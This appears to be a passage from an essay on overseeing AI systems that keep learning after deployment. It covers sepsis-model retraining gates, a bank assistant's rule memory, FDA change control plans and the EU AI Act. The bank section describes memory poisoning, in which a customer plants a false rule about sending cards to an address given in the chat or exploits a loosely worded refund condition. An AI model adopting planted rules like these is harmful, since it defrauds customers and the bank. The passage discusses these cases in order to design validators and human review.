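The remaining design lets the weights change freely as long as the system passes fixed tests. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, built software that makes such decisions for medical AI. They tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They trained an initial version and retrained it ten times as patient data accumulated, and scored every version on the same 4,067 patients, whom they kept out of the training data. The main rules concerned sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases the model caught:

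- The software rejected a version with a sensitivity below 0.65.
- It sent a version to clinicians if its sensitivity was below 0.66, or more than 0.015 below the original version's 0.723.
- It gave conditional approval if the new data differed moderately from the old.
- It approved versions that passed all the checks.

A separate alarm warned when the version in use seemed at risk. The software approved eight of the eleven versions, approved one conditionally, sent one to clinicians and rejected one. Afdideh and colleagues designed the last five rounds to trigger different decisions and chose the thresholds for illustration, so the trial shows that the software can apply such rules but doesn't show that the rules would protect patients.

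Comparing each version with the original prevents small losses from adding up. If the software instead compared each version with the previous one and allowed a loss of 0.015 each time, ten updates could reduce sensitivity from 0.723 to 0.573 and still pass. The rules still need checking for consistency, because the version that went to clinicians had a sensitivity of 0.702, while the next one passed with 0.697, which was further below the original.

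Detecting a change in the patients also requires data from many of them. In a separate test with real records from two hospitals, the software reliably recognised data from the other hospital in batches of 500 patients, with no false alarms, but was much less reliable with batches of 25. A small hospital might wait months for 500 suitable patients. The software also checks only for changes in the patients' measurements, so it could miss a change in how those measurements relate to sepsis.

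To keep a system narrow, its owner would need to test it on tasks outside its job and set a maximum score for them. *AEGIS* doesn't include this kind of test, since medical tests set a minimum score on the job itself. A sepsis model that reads 34 measurements hardly needs such a test, but an assistant that learns from text does.

### One rule in a bank's memory

Suppose a bank uses a customer-service assistant with frozen weights and lets it store at most one rule after each case. Tablan and colleagues tested a system with most of the necessary components in a simulated bank, where memory raised the success rate.

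A customer asks for a refund of a late-payment fee because the bank's app was down on the day the payment was due. The assistant refuses. A supervisor later corrects this, and the assistant drafts a rule:

> WHEN a payment is late because the bank's app was down on the due date THEN refund the late fee and record the reason as "service outage".

In Tablan and colleagues' system, an agent can't save anything during a conversation, so a confident mistake can't enter the memory before feedback arrives. After a failure, the agent sees how its actions differed from the correct ones, and a validator rejects any rule that leaves out an essential detail of the correction. Further filters reject malicious or low-value entries. When a similar case comes up, the agent must search the memory and either follow the rule or explain why it doesn't apply.

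A bad rule could still get in at several points:

- The supervisor may have made an exception for one loyal customer. The validator checks that the rule matches the correction, so it would accept a rule that turned the exception into a policy.
- The assistant may write the condition too loosely, such as "WHEN a customer says the app was down". Anyone could then get a refund by saying so.
- A customer may try to plant a rule by telling the assistant that the bank always sends replacement cards to the address given in the chat.
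- The conversation may stray. If a customer mentions an illness, the assistant might store a rule about how to treat people with that illness.
- The memory software may write a rule itself by combining old ones. A bank that wants one rule per case would have to turn this off or review the results.

Keeping the memory in a separate domain wouldn't stop the rule about illness. In Tablan and colleagues' system, a domain is an isolated store with its own access permissions, and only the wording of its instructions can limit its subject. Their experiment used a general-knowledge domain whose instructions would suit any field. To restrict the subject, the bank could require each rule to use a form. The rule's condition could refer only to listed facts, such as the type of account, the fee and the bank's own record of outages, and its action would have to come from a list of permitted actions with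 fixed maximum amounts. The form would exclude a rule about illness, but it would also exclude some useful lessons.

A human reviewer would read the rule alongside the case. They would check that the supervisor meant it to apply to other customers, that the bank can verify the condition, and that the rule contains no personal details. They would also look for conflicts with existing rules. Finally, they would replay some past cases with the whole memory attached, because entries that are harmless individually can together make an agent less safe.

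No person reviewed the rules in Tablan and colleagues' experiment, so the time needed for human review has to be estimated. If the bank handled 2,000 conversations a day and each review took six minutes, reviewing a rule from every conversation would take 200 hours a day, or 25 full-time reviewers. If only the 5% of conversations with a correction produced rules, review would take 10 hours a day, and most rules could be in use by the next working day.

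That day may cost more than the reviewer's time. At $40 an hour, a six-minute review costs $4. If the same situation comes up twice a day and each wrong answer costs the bank $30, waiting a day costs another $60. Suppose 2% of rules are bad and the reviewer catches 80% of those. If a bad rule would do D dollars of damage before anyone noticed, the review pays for itself when

$$0.02\times0.8\times D>64$$

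or when D is more than $4,000. For a situation that comes up once a month, the wait costs only about $1, and the threshold falls to about $310. The bank could reduce the cost of waiting by having the assistant pass matching cases to staff until a reviewer approves the rule. It could also let small, easily reversed refunds take effect immediately and hold back any rule about addresses, passwords or loans.

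### Approving changes in advance

The bank can decide for itself how to review its assistant's rules, but the maker of a medical device often needs a regulator's permission to change its product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI devices ask for some of that permission in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then carry out those changes without a new submission for each one.

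The guidance isn't binding, but the plans have a basis in statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change to a device that went through the FDA's full approval process normally requires a supplementary application, unless the change is consistent with the maker's plan and the device remains safe and effective.

A plan can cover several of the designs above. Healthcare Dive reports that the maker has to specify whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether they will be the same for every device or vary by clinical site or patient. So the FDA doesn't rule out local or automatic learning in principle, but the planned changes have to be specific enough to test. A plan is not general permission for a device to learn autonomously or take on new uses, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies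 in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out.

Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease without surgery, has already had an update of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the plan required the retrained version to meet the original device's targets for sensitivity and specificity. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the new version could not be meaningfully worse than the old one for particular patient groups. This is central learning with a frozen release, so the device doesn't change between updates. Afdideh and colleagues say that AI devices on the market are generally locked this way.

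Few device makers have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), though the counts differ. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined devices that the FDA authorised over three years; its figures below come from *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covered 2024 alone. Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review*, an industry analysis, covered 2025.

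| Source | Years | AI devices | Devices with a plan | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dabek and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 794 | 43 | 5.4% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 2024 | 168 | 28 | 16.7% |
| Innolitics | 2025 | 295 | 30 | 10% |

The two single-year counts add up to 58 plans, more than Dabek and colleagues found in all three years. Poor records may partly explain the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data to April 2026, identified 34 radiology devices with plans. For nine of them, the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary. The FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025, so use of the plans seems to be growing from a low level.

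### Systems that keep learning under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law and covers more than medicine. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

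Under Article 43(4), a change to a high-risk system that keeps learning after release doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs. A fraud model trained on its own blocked payments would have this problem.

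The Act therefore allows on-the-job learning within limits that the provider sets in advance, but it doesn't say how precise those limits must be. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies this gap and adds that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's separate rules for medical devices, which makers must also follow. Afdideh and colleagues conclude that the EU has no counterpart to the FDA's plans. The Act's exception is similar in principle, but without an established procedure, a maker can't be sure that an assessor will accept its list of changes. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so no enforcement decisions have settled the question.

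The bank's assistant would probably not be high-risk under the Act while it answers questions and refunds fees. But the Act lists assessing creditworthiness as high-risk, and the assistant could start doing that if it learned a rule such as "WHEN a customer has missed two payments THEN refuse a higher credit limit". A reviewer therefore has a legal reason, as well as a safety reason, to look for rules outside the original job.

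### Do these rules protect frozen systems from competition?

Medical rules give frozen devices some protection, because a rival can't release every improvement immediately. Almarie and colleagues found that the FDA took a median of 162 days to authorise an AI device in 2024. At that pace, a maker that needed a new authorisation for each update, and waited for one before applying for the next, could release about two updates a year. A small update might be authorised faster, and some changes need no submission.

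A change control plan removes much of that protection. In the retraining model described earlier, the plan lowers the cost of each update, which makes frequent updates worthwhile for more devices. It also lets the maker sell hospitals a device that will improve, with the kinds of change known in advance. The FDA recently refused to grant a review exemption for software that helps radiologists spot disease. An exemption would have let makers update this software without a plan, so the refusal keeps the plans valuable.

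So far, these plans have had little visible effect on competition because few devices have one. Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and suspect that unidentified barriers are responsible. They found that makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, which is evidence against the idea that only experienced makers can manage the process. Some makers may not want a plan. If scans and patients change slowly, a device may not need enough updates to justify the work.

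The FDA's device rules protect narrow systems more than frozen ones. A maker can specify in advance how it will retrain a model to recognise one lung disease, but not how it will retrain a general assistant that may learn anything from its users, because it doesn't know which new uses to test. This could help a narrow learning device compete with a broad one, even if the broad one were equally accurate. However, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA is relaxing its oversight of tools whose recommendations a clinician can review independently, so a general assistant that advises doctors might avoid the device rules altogether.

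Most of the narrow systems in earlier sections need no such approval. Cursor can release a new version of Tab, and Kuaishou can update its advertising model, without asking a regulator first. In those markets, the law doesn't protect frozen systems or give suppliers much reason to keep their systems' learning within limits.

### Why keep the limits if a competitor drops them?

Suppose two suppliers sell the bank's assistant. One has people review each new rule, and the other lets every rule take effect immediately. The second supplier saves the cost of reviewers, its assistant learns each rule a day sooner, and it may be able to offer new services as the assistant picks up other work. In Hagiu and Wright's model, a supplier whose product learns faster can win the whole market, so even a supplier that prefers tight limits may feel it has to loosen them.

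Liability and customers' demands for audits could change that calculation. Let a be the extra yearly profit from loosening the limits, q the added yearly chance of a serious failure and D the damages the supplier would have to pay. If R is the yearly profit from customers who would leave without an audit, the supplier does better by keeping the limits when

$$qD+R\ge a$$

Suppose a is $2 million, q is 2% and D is $50 million. The expected damages are $1 million, which is less than a, so damages alone won't keep the limits in place. If customers worth $1.5 million a year also insist on an audit, the total is $2.5 million and the supplier keeps the limits. But a supplier with only $20 million in assets can't pay more than $20 million in damages, so its expected loss from damages is $400,000. The total falls to $1.9 million, and loosening the limits becomes profitable. Strict liability therefore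 works better against large firms, unless small ones have to carry insurance.

There is little direct evidence that liability keeps learning systems within bounds. A court needs proof of harm, which is hard to get when a system deteriorates slowly. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports of harm or malfunction involving AI medical devices. The review found the FDA's reporting system inadequate for judging the devices' safety. A gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as a reportable event, so the people it harms may never learn that the device changed.

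It is also discouraging that customers haven't forced suppliers to publish more about their products. Of the devices the FDA authorised in 2024, only 29% had public summaries that gave both sensitivity and specificity. The preprint on radiology devices found that the plans' public summaries described neither continuous monitoring nor the drift that would trigger retraining. Hospitals may get more information privately.

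Common rules have better evidence behind them. AI medical devices generally stay locked after authorisation, and makers that want to update them have begun to use the FDA's plans. A competitor can't gain an advantage by letting its device learn freely if it can't legally sell that device. But regulators were already checking medical devices before sale, so this is weak evidence about whether a government could impose similar rules on office software that companies already update every day.

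Drexler replies differently, arguing that competition gives firms little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Even if he's right, a bank could keep every strategic decision with its managers and still stop reviewing its assistant's rules. He also concedes that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons, which is a risk for any assistant that learns from customer ratings.

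Looser limits sometimes make a product worse, though the objection also assumes they make it better. *Living Context Graphs* found this with unfiltered rules, and *ESCROW* found it with unchecked revisions. Suppliers therefore have a commercial reason to keep the checks that catch bad lessons. They have much less reason to limit the range of tasks an assistant can learn, because one that has correctly learned to handle loans as well as late fees is worth more to the bank.
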